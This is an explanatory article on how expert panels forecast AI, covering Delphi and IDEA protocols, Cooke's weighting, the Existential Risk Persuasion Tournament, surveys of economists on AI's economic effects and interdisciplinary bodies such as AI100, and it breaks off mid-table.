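In many experiments, discussion makes estimates somewhat more accurate, especially when people also answer in private. There is much less evidence on whether it helps with long-range questions about AI. Experts and superforecasters who argued for four months in 2022 barely changed each other's minds, and the outcomes that would show who was right are years or decades away.

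### Open committees

Members of an open committee, usually led by a chair, read the same material, discuss it and settle on a number. Such committees are cheap to run and let people explain complicated points. But later estimates tend to stay close to the first number mentioned, an effect psychologists call anchoring, and junior members often defer to senior ones.

Committees also spend too much time on what everyone already knows. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies of group problem-solving. In the hardest version of the task, experimenters divided the important facts among the members so that nobody could find the right answer alone. These groups were eight times less likely to find it than groups whose members all had every fact. This is a serious problem for an interdisciplinary panel, whose main advantage is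 that the economist and the computer scientist know different things.

Open discussion can still make forecasts more accurate. The Good Judgment Project, the research program that identified the first superforecasters, randomly assigned some of its volunteers to online teams. Team members shared articles and arguments, but each entered their own forecast. In the first year, teams were 23% more accurate on average than people working alone, according to Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015). Most of the questions were about geopolitics and resolved within months, so the teams soon learned which of their arguments had been good.

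Several small groups may also do better than one large group. Navajas and colleagues (2018), in *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds*, asked a live audience of 5,180 people questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone and then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. The groups were separate, so a bad argument in one couldn't mislead the others. But discussion can correct a wrong height for a tower much more easily than a wrong date for AGI, because most people have some idea of how tall buildings are.

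### The Delphi method

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get the benefits of a committee without the deference. It has four steps:

1. Each expert answers the questions privately and gives reasons.
2. A facilitator collects the answers and sends everyone a summary, without names.
3. Each expert reads the summary and may revise their answers.
4. The facilitator repeats this for one or more rounds, then reports the median or mean of the last answers.

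The best-known review of the Delphi technique's accuracy is Rowe and Wright's *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999). In 12 studies, Delphi groups were more accurate than the simple average of estimates from people who had never interacted. They were less accurate in two studies and tied in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons, worse in one and equally well in two.

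The first of these results matters more for deciding whether to hold a review, because averaging separate answers takes almost no effort. This result suggests that the feedback itself helped. However, many of the studies asked students questions with known answers, such as facts from an almanac. Experts forecasting new technology have less evidence to rely on, and the summary may contain no information that would correct a shared mistake.

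### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It keeps Delphi's private answers but lets the experts talk to each other between two rounds.

In the first round, each expert investigates the question alone and gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the first two. The facilitator then shows everyone the answers, and the experts discuss why they differ and whether they understood the question the same way. They don't have to agree, and each then makes a second private estimate. The facilitator averages these second estimates.

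Before averaging, the facilitator has to make the ranges comparable. Suppose an expert's best guess for a date is 2035, and they are 60% confident it will fall between 2030 and 2045. To turn this into an 80% range, the facilitator multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60. The range becomes roughly 2028 to 2048.

Hemming and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol*, tested the method on 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. They randomly divided 76 people into eight groups and scored the answers once the events had happened. The group averages almost always beat the individuals, and both were more accurate in the second round, after discussion. Because the study compared the same people before and after discussion, some of the improvement may have come from thinking about each question twice.

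An IDEA discussion would probably help with AI forecasts when experts understand the question differently. For example, an expert who thought full automation of labor (FAOL) meant that firms had actually automated every job might change their forecast by decades after learning the correct definition, even without new evidence about AI.

### Cooke's method of weighting experts

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that relies on testing instead of discussion. Experts answer the questions of interest along with test questions, whose answers the organizers know or soon will but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

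These three values create four intervals. A well-calibrated expert should find that 5% of the true answers fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. Cooke measures how far the expert's actual shares differ from these:

D = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)]

N is the number of test questions, and s₁ to s₄ are the shares of true answers that fell in each interval. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. Cooke multiplies it by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, to get the expert's weight. Experts with very poor calibration can get zero weight.

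Suppose Ana and Ben each answer 20 test questions. The true answers fall in Ana's four intervals 1, 8, 10 and 1 times, so her D is 0.22 and her calibration score is 0.97. They fall in Ben's 3, 7, 7 and 3 times, so his D is 6.1. His calibration score is only 0.10 because six true answers fell outside his ranges, when only two should have. Even if Ben's information score is twice Ana's, she gets about 82% of the total weight.

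*Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) tested the method on 33 professional studies. Colson and Cooke based each expert's weight on their answers to 80% of the test questions in a study, then scored the combined forecasts on the rest. On a measure that multiplied calibration by information, forecasts weighted this way beat equally weighted ones in 26 of the 33 studies. The advantage came from narrower ranges. Equal weighting was better calibrated, so someone who mainly wants to avoid overconfidence might still prefer it.

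AI forecasters could use benchmark scores and company revenue as test questions, but it would be hard to find enough independent ones, because many of the answers depend on how fast language models improve. Twenty such questions would provide closer to one question's worth of evidence than twenty, so Cooke's formula would exaggerate the difference between a lucky forecaster and an unlucky one.

The method also assumes that people who do well on the test questions will do well on the real ones. So far, accuracy on short-range AI questions has had little relation to people's long-range views. For catastrophic risks, there are hardly any outcomes to build a test from. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026) add that experts struggle to give informed judgments without earlier data to calibrate against, and that few people know both AI and a field such as biological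 weapons well enough.

### When a wider range of views helps

All these methods except the open committee end by combining separate estimates. A simple identity shows what an equal-weight average can achieve. If the estimates are x₁, x₂ and so on, their average is m and the truth is T, then

(m − T)² = average of (xᵢ − T)² − average of (xᵢ − m)²

The squared error of a panel's average forecast equals the average squared error of its members' forecasts minus the variance of those forecasts. The average forecast is therefore never less accurate, by this measure, than the members are on average, and for a given level of individual error, more disagreement makes it more accurate. People often cite this as an argument for diverse panels.

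But adding a member changes both terms. Suppose three experts forecast that an AI system will arrive in 2030, 2040 and 2050, respectively, and a reviewer who thinks the panel is too optimistic adds a skeptic who forecasts 2060. The system then arrives in 2027.

| Panel | Average date | Average squared error | Variance | Panel misses by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030, 2040, 2050 | 2040 | 236 | 67 | 13 years |
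| 2030, 2040, 2050, 2060 | 2045 | 449 | 125 | 18 years |

Adding the skeptic nearly doubles the variance of the forecasts, which by itself would reduce the panel's error, but it raises the average squared error by much more. If the system had arrived in 2055 instead, adding the skeptic would have reduced the panel's error from 15 years to 10.

Diversity helps when errors fall on both sides of the truth, because they then partly cancel. In the 2027 case everyone's estimate was too late, so their errors couldn't cancel. A fourth member would have improved the forecast by giving any date before 2040 and worsened it by giving any later date. A panel's organizers can't tell from a person's field alone whether adding their estimate will make the forecast more accurate.

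### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose the original three experts discuss their dates, and each moves 60% of the way toward the group's average. Their dates are now 2036, 2040 and 2044. The average is still 2040, so the panel still misses by 13 years.

The members' average squared error has fallen from 236 to 180, so a study that scored individuals could truthfully report that discussion made them more accurate. But the panel's range has become more misleading, because the true date was three years outside it before the discussion and is now nine years outside.

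Lorenz and colleagues (2011) found much the same in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*. They asked 144 students to estimate facts over several rounds and let some of them see other people's answers. Seeing those answers brought the estimates closer together and made the students more confident, but it didn't make the average more accurate.

The panel's average improves when experts who are further from the truth change their forecasts more than those who are closer. If the expert who said 2030 keeps that date and the one who said 2050 moves to 2040, the average falls to about 2037 and its error shrinks to 10 years. This is likely when the more accurate experts also have the best arguments and the others can recognize them. If the expert who won't move is just the most senior or the most stubborn, the average can get worse.

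Delphi's anonymity removes most deference to individuals, but people can still defer to the majority. An expert who sees that nearly everyone else chose 2040 may move their own forecast toward that date without reading any of the others' reasons. This is sensible if the others reached it independently, but not if most of them took it from the same well-known forecast.

Dropout can also make experts appear to agree more than they did before. If the expert who said 2030 leaves after the first round, the remaining dates average 2045 and their range shrinks from 20 years to 10, although nobody has changed their mind. Experts whose views are far from the group's may be especially likely to leave, because they have more to explain in each round. A fair comparison between rounds therefore includes only people who answered in both.

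### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) is the largest test of how discussion affects long-range AI forecasts. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but other accounts reverse these numbers. The experts included people who studied nuclear war and pandemics, so only some specialized in AI.

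According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organizers hoped that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to agree on good estimates. They spent about six months writing definitions, some of them pages long, so that everyone would be discussing the same events.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined online teams made up of either superforecasters or experts. In the third stage, the organizers combined the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. In the last stage, each team read the reasons another team had written, and its members could revise their forecasts again. Clancy (2023) reports in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

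The organizers gave prizes for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They could score short-range forecasts against what happened, but the answers to questions about 2100 will come too late to award prizes. For those questions, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for correctly predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will answer.

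Reciprocal scoring, which scores forecasters on how well they predict another group's forecasts, gives them a reason to think hard about a question that won't resolve in their lifetime. It works if everyone expects the other group to be trying to forecast accurately. But it can't correct an error that both groups share, because the error doesn't lower anyone's score.

### How little the two groups converged

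Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months, neither the experts nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views. The experts still put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause at 6%, and the superforecasters put it at 1%, according to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

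The groups also ended far apart on AI timelines. They forecast when a single AI system would meet four conditions close to those Metaculus uses for general AI, except that the system would have to play an old video game instead of assembling a model car. The median forecast was 2046 among AI experts and 2060 among superforecasters. The AI experts gave a 46% chance that Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, while the superforecasters gave 20.5%.

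Hadshar also reports how the spread of answers changed within each group. The table shows the change in the standard deviation of people's median estimates over the tournament.

| Question | Group | People who answered | Change in spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of advanced AI | Superforecasters | 32–34 | −38% |
| Date of advanced AI | AI experts | 9 | +35% |
| Whether Bostrom will affirm AGI | Superforecasters | 27–32 | −42% |
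| Whether Bostrom will affirm AGI | AI experts | 5 | +207% |

The superforecasters' forecasts moved closer together, while the AI experts' forecasts moved further apart. The figures for the experts are weak evidence because, in a group of five or nine, one person can change the spread a lot.

The superforecasters' figures are more reliable, but they don't show that anyone learned much. Their spread fell by 38%, which would also happen if each person moved 38% of the way toward the group's average simply because it was the average. They may well have spent four months converging on a date that was decades too late. Their median was 2060, while the Metaculus median is now 2030 for a version of the question that also requires robotics.

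Discussion did not make the superforecasters' views consistent either. In a post-tournament survey that offered no rewards, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. Only about 26% of superforecasters put the chance at 50% or more, yet about 38% agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, or by 2072. Superforecasters also gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. A reviewer who knew nothing about AI could have caught this error, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100.

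Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views because they had little fear of soon being proved wrong. In support of this, they found that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. These people also overestimated how worried others were.

Another possible explanation is that participants didn't engage seriously with each other's arguments. This seems less likely, because a later project in which 22 people each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on AI risk also produced very little convergence. The tournament participants may also have already heard most of the arguments, in which case hearing them again gave them little reason to change their forecasts.

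It is not clear whether the superforecasters or the experts should have deferred to the other group. They were about equally accurate on short-range questions, though the experts' forecasts of AI progress had smaller errors. Deferring to the AI experts on AI questions would probably have improved the superforecasters' short-range forecasts, but that is only weak evidence of whose date for AGI was better.

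### The MIT FutureTech Delphi study

In a much larger Delphi study, MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks in three rounds from September to November 2025. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The experts forecast AI's effects rather than its capabilities.

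For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming that governments and companies take no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they take practical, cost-effective ones. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 answers.

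After each of the first two rounds, the organizers showed the experts charts of the group's answers and the anonymous comments. A summary written by a language model appeared above the comments. Such a summary saves time, but if it leaves out a good argument, it can also sway everyone in the same direction.

On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming no new measures. Their highest average estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. It fell to 12% when they assumed practical measures would be taken.

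Saeri and colleagues report the final answers but not how much the answers changed between rounds. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether discussion changed the forecasts, which is the main thing a Delphi study could show about review. Someone may be able to work this out from their published data.

Small changes in the experts' answers would be hard to interpret. The organizers pre-filled each expert's earlier answers, so leaving them unchanged was easiest. An expert facing two dozen risks might keep an answer out of conviction or because changing it was too much work. Dropout adds to the difficulty, since 58 of the 272 experts (21%) did not complete all three rounds.

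The study did measure agreement on two other matters: who is most vulnerable to each risk, and who is responsible for dealing with it. Experts rated both from 1 to 5. The main rule counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. (The supplementary notes say 50% instead of 60%.) Experts reached consensus in 81% of cases when the median for vulnerability was 5, compared with 14% when it was 3.

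Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable, but some of this agreement follows from how medians work on a five-point scale. The median can be 5 only if at least half of the experts choose 5, but it can be 3 even if the answers are spread evenly from 1 to 5.

Saeri and colleagues set no consensus rule for the chances of catastrophe, and the experts disagreed sharply about them, so few may have given estimates close to the 21.5% average. The researchers also warn that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists may be most worried about their own subject. More rounds wouldn't correct this bias, because if most of the panel starts too high, its members can learn from each other's comments and still end up too high.

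The experts' answers also depended on how the organizers asked. Relying too heavily on AI ranked eighth out of 24 risks when all the experts chose the three that concerned them most, but 20th when specialists rated severity. The wider group may have been swayed by risks often in the news, or may have cared about harms that the severity scale missed.

The study also leaves open how likely it is that at least one catastrophe will happen, because the organizers asked about each risk separately. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If the risks overlapped almost completely, the chance would be little more than the 21.5% for the most likely one. The organizers could have learned which of these the experts believed by adding one question about the overall chance, and that question would have been easier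 to score in 2030 than 24 overlapping ones.

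## What do economists, social scientists and ethicists change in a forecast?

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) puts the same questions to economists and technologists, and its organizers found almost no difference between the two groups in how fast they expect AI to progress. People who want economists on review panels often assume that economists expect slower progress, and LEAP is the most direct test of that assumption.

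Murphy and colleagues compared the forecasts of 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. They used every forecast from the first three surveys for which a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster AI progress. This gave 408 comparisons, one for each of the six pairs of groups on each of 68 forecasts. Only 32 of the comparisons (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 20. The comparisons are not independent, because the same people forecast the same quantity for several years, so the extra 12 may also be due to chance.

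Each test ranks the answers of two groups together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. Cliff's delta measures the size of the difference. For a computer scientist and an economist chosen at random, delta is the chance that the computer scientist expects faster progress minus the chance that the economist does. A delta of zero means neither group tends to expect faster progress than the other.

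With groups this small, a difference between computer scientists and economists is significant only if delta is at least

1.96 × √((76 + 68 + 1) / (3 × 76 × 68)) = 0.19

The average delta between LEAP's experts and the public was 0.16. If economists differed from computer scientists by that much, the test would miss the difference on most questions. But a consistent gap would show up as a pattern across many questions, and Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences. The result therefore counts against a large gap between the fields, but doesn't rule out a small one.

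LEAP's panelists answered separately, so this is evidence about the effect of who is on a panel, not the effect of discussion. It suggests that adding economists will not by itself lower a panel's capability forecasts. But economists who agree to answer monthly questions about AI may take it more seriously than most of their colleagues.

### Growth and jobs in three scenarios

The fields differ more about what AI will do to the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Nearly all the economists worked on AI, growth or technological change. The survey took eight hours on average.

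Respondents first gave the chance that each of three scenarios would best describe AI at the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
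- **Rapid:** AI beats people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone uses it. Respondents forecast the American economy under each scenario. The table gives the average probability economists assigned to each scenario and their median forecasts. Labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

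| Scenario | Chance | Yearly growth, 2025–29 | Yearly growth, 2045–49 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 61.5% | 59.2% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 60.7% | 57.0% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 59.3% | 55.0% |
| Overall forecast | | 2.5% | 2.5% | 61.0% | 58.3% |

By 2050, labor force participation is 4.2 percentage points lower in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. In a population of about 270 million adults, that is about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million lost jobs. The economists' unemployment forecast rises only to 6%, which is possible because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed.

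The other groups expected more growth from the same AI, especially in the long run.

| Group, rapid scenario | Yearly growth, 2025–29 | Yearly growth, 2045–49 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.3% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
| AI industry and policy specialists | 3.7% | 5.3% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 3.7% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| Public | 3.5% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

An economy that grows by 5.3% a year doubles in 13 years, and one that grows by 3.5% doubles in 20. Both rates are far below the 30% a year that some writers on advanced AI have discussed.

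LEAP's panelists answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, and Karger and colleagues report the computer scientists' answers separately. The median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, and the median computer scientist gave it 15%. In that scenario, the median forecast for growth up to 2030 was 3.0% among economists and 5.0% among computer scientists. For participation in 2050, the medians were 55% and 50%. The economists therefore thought rapid progress in AI slightly more likely but expected it to affect the economy less. Only about 50 people from each field answered, and half of the computer scientists gave growth forecasts outside the range from 3.5% to 9.3%, so the exact gap between the fields is uncertain.

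An economist who joined a panel of computer scientists would therefore probably leave its capability forecasts unchanged and lower its growth forecasts. Nobody knows yet whether that would make the growth forecasts more accurate, and the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), leaves open whether economists or AI experts will prove right. Growth up to 2030 may not show which group is right, because all four groups' overall forecasts for that period are between 2.4% and 2.5%, and they differ mainly about a scenario that may not happen.

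### Do economists disagree about AI or about its effects?

Karger and colleagues divided the variation in the economists' forecasts into four parts, after combining the slow and moderate scenarios into one. For growth up to 2030, the parts were:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
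| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Nearly all of the disagreement was about the consequences of AI rather than its progress. For participation in 2050, disagreement about consequences accounted for 39.7% of the variation and disagreement about progress for 0.2%.

The economists disagreed about how fast AI will advance. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a chance of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. But changing the chance of the rapid scenario hardly changes the growth forecast, because the median economist expects growth to be only about one percentage point higher in that scenario. Weighting the economists' growth forecasts for the three scenarios by the chance of each gives 2.5%. If a computer scientist persuaded them that the rapid scenario was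 50% likely instead of 14%, the same calculation would give 2.8%.

The result could reverse in a group that expected rapid progress to raise growth more. Karger and colleagues illustrate their method with two hypothetical forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% and 2.4%. Here, disagreement about AI's progress accounts for 11% of the variation, and disagreement about its consequences accounts for 3%.

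That may be why Tom Cunningham concluded the opposite in 2025, that forecasters disagree about AI and not about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may lack the people in the industry with the most extreme views. They also note that two people who both chose the rapid scenario may have imagined different AI, for example with better or worse robots, so some apparent disagreement about economics may have been about technology. A panel's organizers should find out whether their own members disagree about technology or economics before deciding whose expertise would help.

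### Acemoglu's calculation and the growth models

Economists' methods explain much of the gap between AI's impressive abilities and ordinary economic growth. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu estimates AI's effect on productivity using a version of Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, when AI cuts the cost of some tasks, the economy's productivity rises by roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average cost saving on them.

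Acemoglu uses four inputs to estimate that those tasks make up 4.6% of GDP and that the average saving is 14.4%, which gives the ten-year gain of about 0.66% mentioned earlier. He lowers this to 0.53% because some later tasks depend on context and have no objective measure of success, which will make them harder for AI to learn.

The gain is spread over ten years, so it adds only about 0.07 percentage points to growth each year. A blogger at Marginal Revolution, in a post also called *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, warned readers not to mistake a ten-year gain of 0.71%, the estimate in an earlier version of the paper, for 0.71 points every year. The blogger found the yearly figure plausible, although it is ten times higher. Karger and colleagues cite other economists' estimates of 0.25 to 0.6 points a year (Filippucci, Gal and Schief) and 0.5 to 1.3 points a year (Aghion and Bunel).

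All of these treat AI mainly as a cheaper way to do existing work. Another family of models asks what happens if AI also does research, and so produces the ideas that make everything else more productive. Let g be the yearly growth of technology and n the yearly growth of research effort. Ideas get harder to find, so let each 1% improvement in technology raise the effort needed for the next one by β%. Growth speeds up while n is greater than βg and slows down while it is smaller, so it settles at

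g = n / β

With human researchers, n can't stay far above population growth for long. If n is 2% and β is 2, technology improves by 1% a year. If AI then takes over all of the research, and companies expand its effort by 30% a year by building more chips, growth rises toward 15% a year. It starts at 1% and reaches about 3.6% after five years and 8.8% after ten. By then technology is about 50% better than at the start, compared with about 10% if people had kept doing the research.

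These inputs are invented, but no plausible change to Acemoglu's four inputs could produce a gain that large, because his formula does not let AI improve technology. In the models that Trammell and Korinek reviewed in 2023, AI can automate production as well as research. A larger economy can then pay for more research, which makes the economy larger still, and growth may never settle at a steady rate. Karger and colleagues also cite Erdil and Besiroglu, who estimated a roughly even chance of explosive growth by 2100 if companies develop AI that can broadly replace human labor.

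Acemoglu and the growth theorists can accept each other's mathematics because they are modeling different kinds of AI. Which model to use depends largely on whether AI will soon do all of research or only parts of it, and economists need AI researchers to help answer that.

### Bottlenecks, investment and delay

If AI does only part of a job, the people doing the rest can slow it down. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured this with data from more than 100,000 software developers. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active ones from a year earlier, when fewer people used the tools. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

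| Output | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose 180%, but releases rose only 30%. People still had to review the code, combine it and decide what to publish. Developers have also published more new apps since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four marketplaces Demirer and colleagues examined. Either many of the extra apps are poor or users take time to find them.

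Economists describe such bottlenecks with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which is low. In a simple case with one stage and equal weights, an elasticity of 0.25 means that

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the work AI speeds up and H is the work people still do, and both start at 1. Doubling A raises output by 21%. Multiplying A by ten raises output by 26%, and further increases add almost nothing. If the elasticity were 1, doubling A would raise output by 41%, and multiplying A by ten would more than triple output.

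This is good evidence that forecasters can't infer economic effects directly from a coding benchmark. It is weaker evidence about 2030, because H may change. The bottleneck will ease if AI learns to review and release software as well as write it. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, and programmers who adopt new tools may differ from those who don't in ways that matching can't account for.

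The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey most often gave slow and uneven adoption as the reason for their modest forecasts. Many compared AI with electrification, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned the investments AI needs, such as power plants, data centers and robotic factories, which take years to build. Firms spend money on these and on reorganizing before they become more productive.

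Slower adoption reduces yearly growth even if the final gain is the same. If AI eventually makes the economy 10% more productive and firms adopt it evenly over five years, it adds about 2 percentage points to growth each year. If they take 25 years, it adds 0.4. The surveyed economists expect something closer to the second case. In the rapid scenario, where AI outperforms people at most tasks by 2030, their median forecast is that generative AI will assist with only 24% of working hours that year and 62% in 2050.

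### What other social scientists add

Economists often treat AI adoption as a matter of cost, but it also depends on habits, laws and politics. According to the Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, AI wrote 29% of new code in the United States in early 2025 and 12% in China. Less experienced programmers used it most, but the productivity gains went to experienced ones. A forecast based on how many people use AI could therefore overstate its effects, and a sociologist of work might know why experienced programmers use it less even though they gain more from it.

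Institutions can matter as much as technology in a forecast. LEAP's median expert expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. A good forecast has to consider how quickly the cars will learn to drive in new cities, whether each city and state will allow them, and how voters will react to accidents. Political scientists and legal scholars study the last two questions.

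The economists' own answers suggest that policy could affect labor force participation more than the speed of AI progress. They estimated that a universal basic income of $1,000 a month would lower participation in 2030 by two percentage points, and that a job guarantee would raise it by one or two, depending on how fast AI advances. The two policies therefore differ by three or four points, compared with 2.2 points between slow and rapid AI progress. A job guarantee was supported by 13.7% of economists and 57.1% of the public, so economists who assume that governments will share their preferences may forecast the wrong policy.

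A published forecast can also change what it predicts. Suppose the chance of mass unemployment is 60% without a published forecast, and the government's response to a forecast lowers that chance by 5 points for every 10 points of published probability. If a panel publishes 60%, the real chance falls to 30%. The only forecast that remains correct after publication is 40%, because 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 40. Forecasts can also make the predicted outcome more likely. If students avoid a profession because they expect AI to take it over, the resulting shortage gives employers more reason to automate it.

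The panel in this example has to decide whether it is predicting or warning. If it publishes 60% and unemployment stays low, it will get a poor accuracy score for what may have been a useful warning. It could avoid the problem by publishing two forecasts, one that assumes no response and one that includes the response it expects.

These are reasons to expect social scientists to improve forecasts of AI's effects, but they don't prove that social scientists do. Neither LEAP nor Karger and colleagues had a separate group of sociologists, historians or political scientists, so we can't tell from their data whether people in these fields forecast AI's effects more accurately than others.

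### The values inside a forecast

Ethicists can help with choices that forecasters make, often without noticing, before and after they estimate a probability. They have no special knowledge of when a technology will arrive, so there is little reason to expect them to make predicted dates more accurate.

One choice in a forecast is whose outcomes to report. In the economists' forecasts for 2050, rapid progress raises the median household's yearly income from about $93,000 to $100,000, after inflation. It also raises the richest tenth of households' share of wealth from 75% to 80%, and lowers workers' share of national income from 50% to 45%. Average life satisfaction, on a scale of 0 to 10, falls from 6.7 to 6.5. The scenario would look good in a report that gave only the median income, but bad in one that gave only the richest tenth's share of wealth or workers' share of income. All of these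 figures are for the United States, so they leave out people elsewhere whom American AI may affect.

Judging whether AI's overall effect will be good or bad requires deciding how much each outcome matters. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, 72.7% of experts thought AI would make Americans better at solving problems over the next 20 years, and 68.4% thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Overall, 57.5% expected a positive effect. Someone who cares more about relationships could accept all of an expert's predictions and still reject that overall judgment.

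Another choice is which mistake would be worse. Preparing for an event is worthwhile if

p > C / L

where p is the chance of the event, C is the cost of preparing and L is the loss that preparing would prevent. At the economists' 14% chance of rapid progress, a government should prepare if the preparations would prevent a loss at least seven times their cost. An official who thinks the rapid scenario unlikely may still have good reason to plan for it.

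That judgment belongs in the decision, not in the probability. If panelists raise the probability from 14% to 30% because the possible harm is serious, an official who then weighs the harm will count it twice. The same applies to lowering a probability for fear of causing alarm. An ethicist on a panel should therefore help set C and L, or say whose losses they include, and leave p to the forecasters.

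Definitions also reflect values. LEAP's definition of AGI covers only "economically useful" non-physical tasks in paid occupations, which leaves out raising children or caring for a parent at home. Karger and colleagues asked which scenario fits best overall, so respondents who expected AI to be brilliant at research but robots to be clumsy had to decide which mattered more. A respondent who cares mostly about science might choose the rapid scenario, while one who cares about household work might choose the moderate one, even if they agree about everything AI can do.

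## What have interdisciplinary panels on AI done with forecasts so far?

Several bodies bring AI researchers together with economists, lawyers, social scientists or ethicists to assess AI for governments and the public. There is no documented case of any of them changing a technologist's predicted date and the new date proving right. The closest case was in January 2025, when the chair of an international panel warned that AI might be advancing faster than the panel had suggested in its finished report.

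### The One Hundred Year Study on AI

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), based at Stanford, has the longest record, with reports in 2016, 2021 and November 2026. Its founder, the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, traces the idea to a 2008–09 panel on AI's long-term future, whose questions were too large for one study. According to AI100, he proposed a century-long program, and Stanford accepted it in 2014.

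A Standing Committee from computer science, sociology, ethics, economics and other fields frames the questions. It invites a chair, and together they fill a Study Panel, according to *AI100 report hones in on latest social, ethical issues around artificial intelligence* (The Brown Daily Herald, 2021). The panel then writes the report. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) names some of the latest panel's 12 members, including its chair, Michael Wooldridge of Oxford. *AI100 Langzeitstudie untersucht, wie sich KI entwickelt hat* (idw, 2026) names three more. The table is a rough count by each person's main field.

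| Report | Panel members | AI and computer science | Other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 17 | 13 | 4, including an economist and a lawyer |
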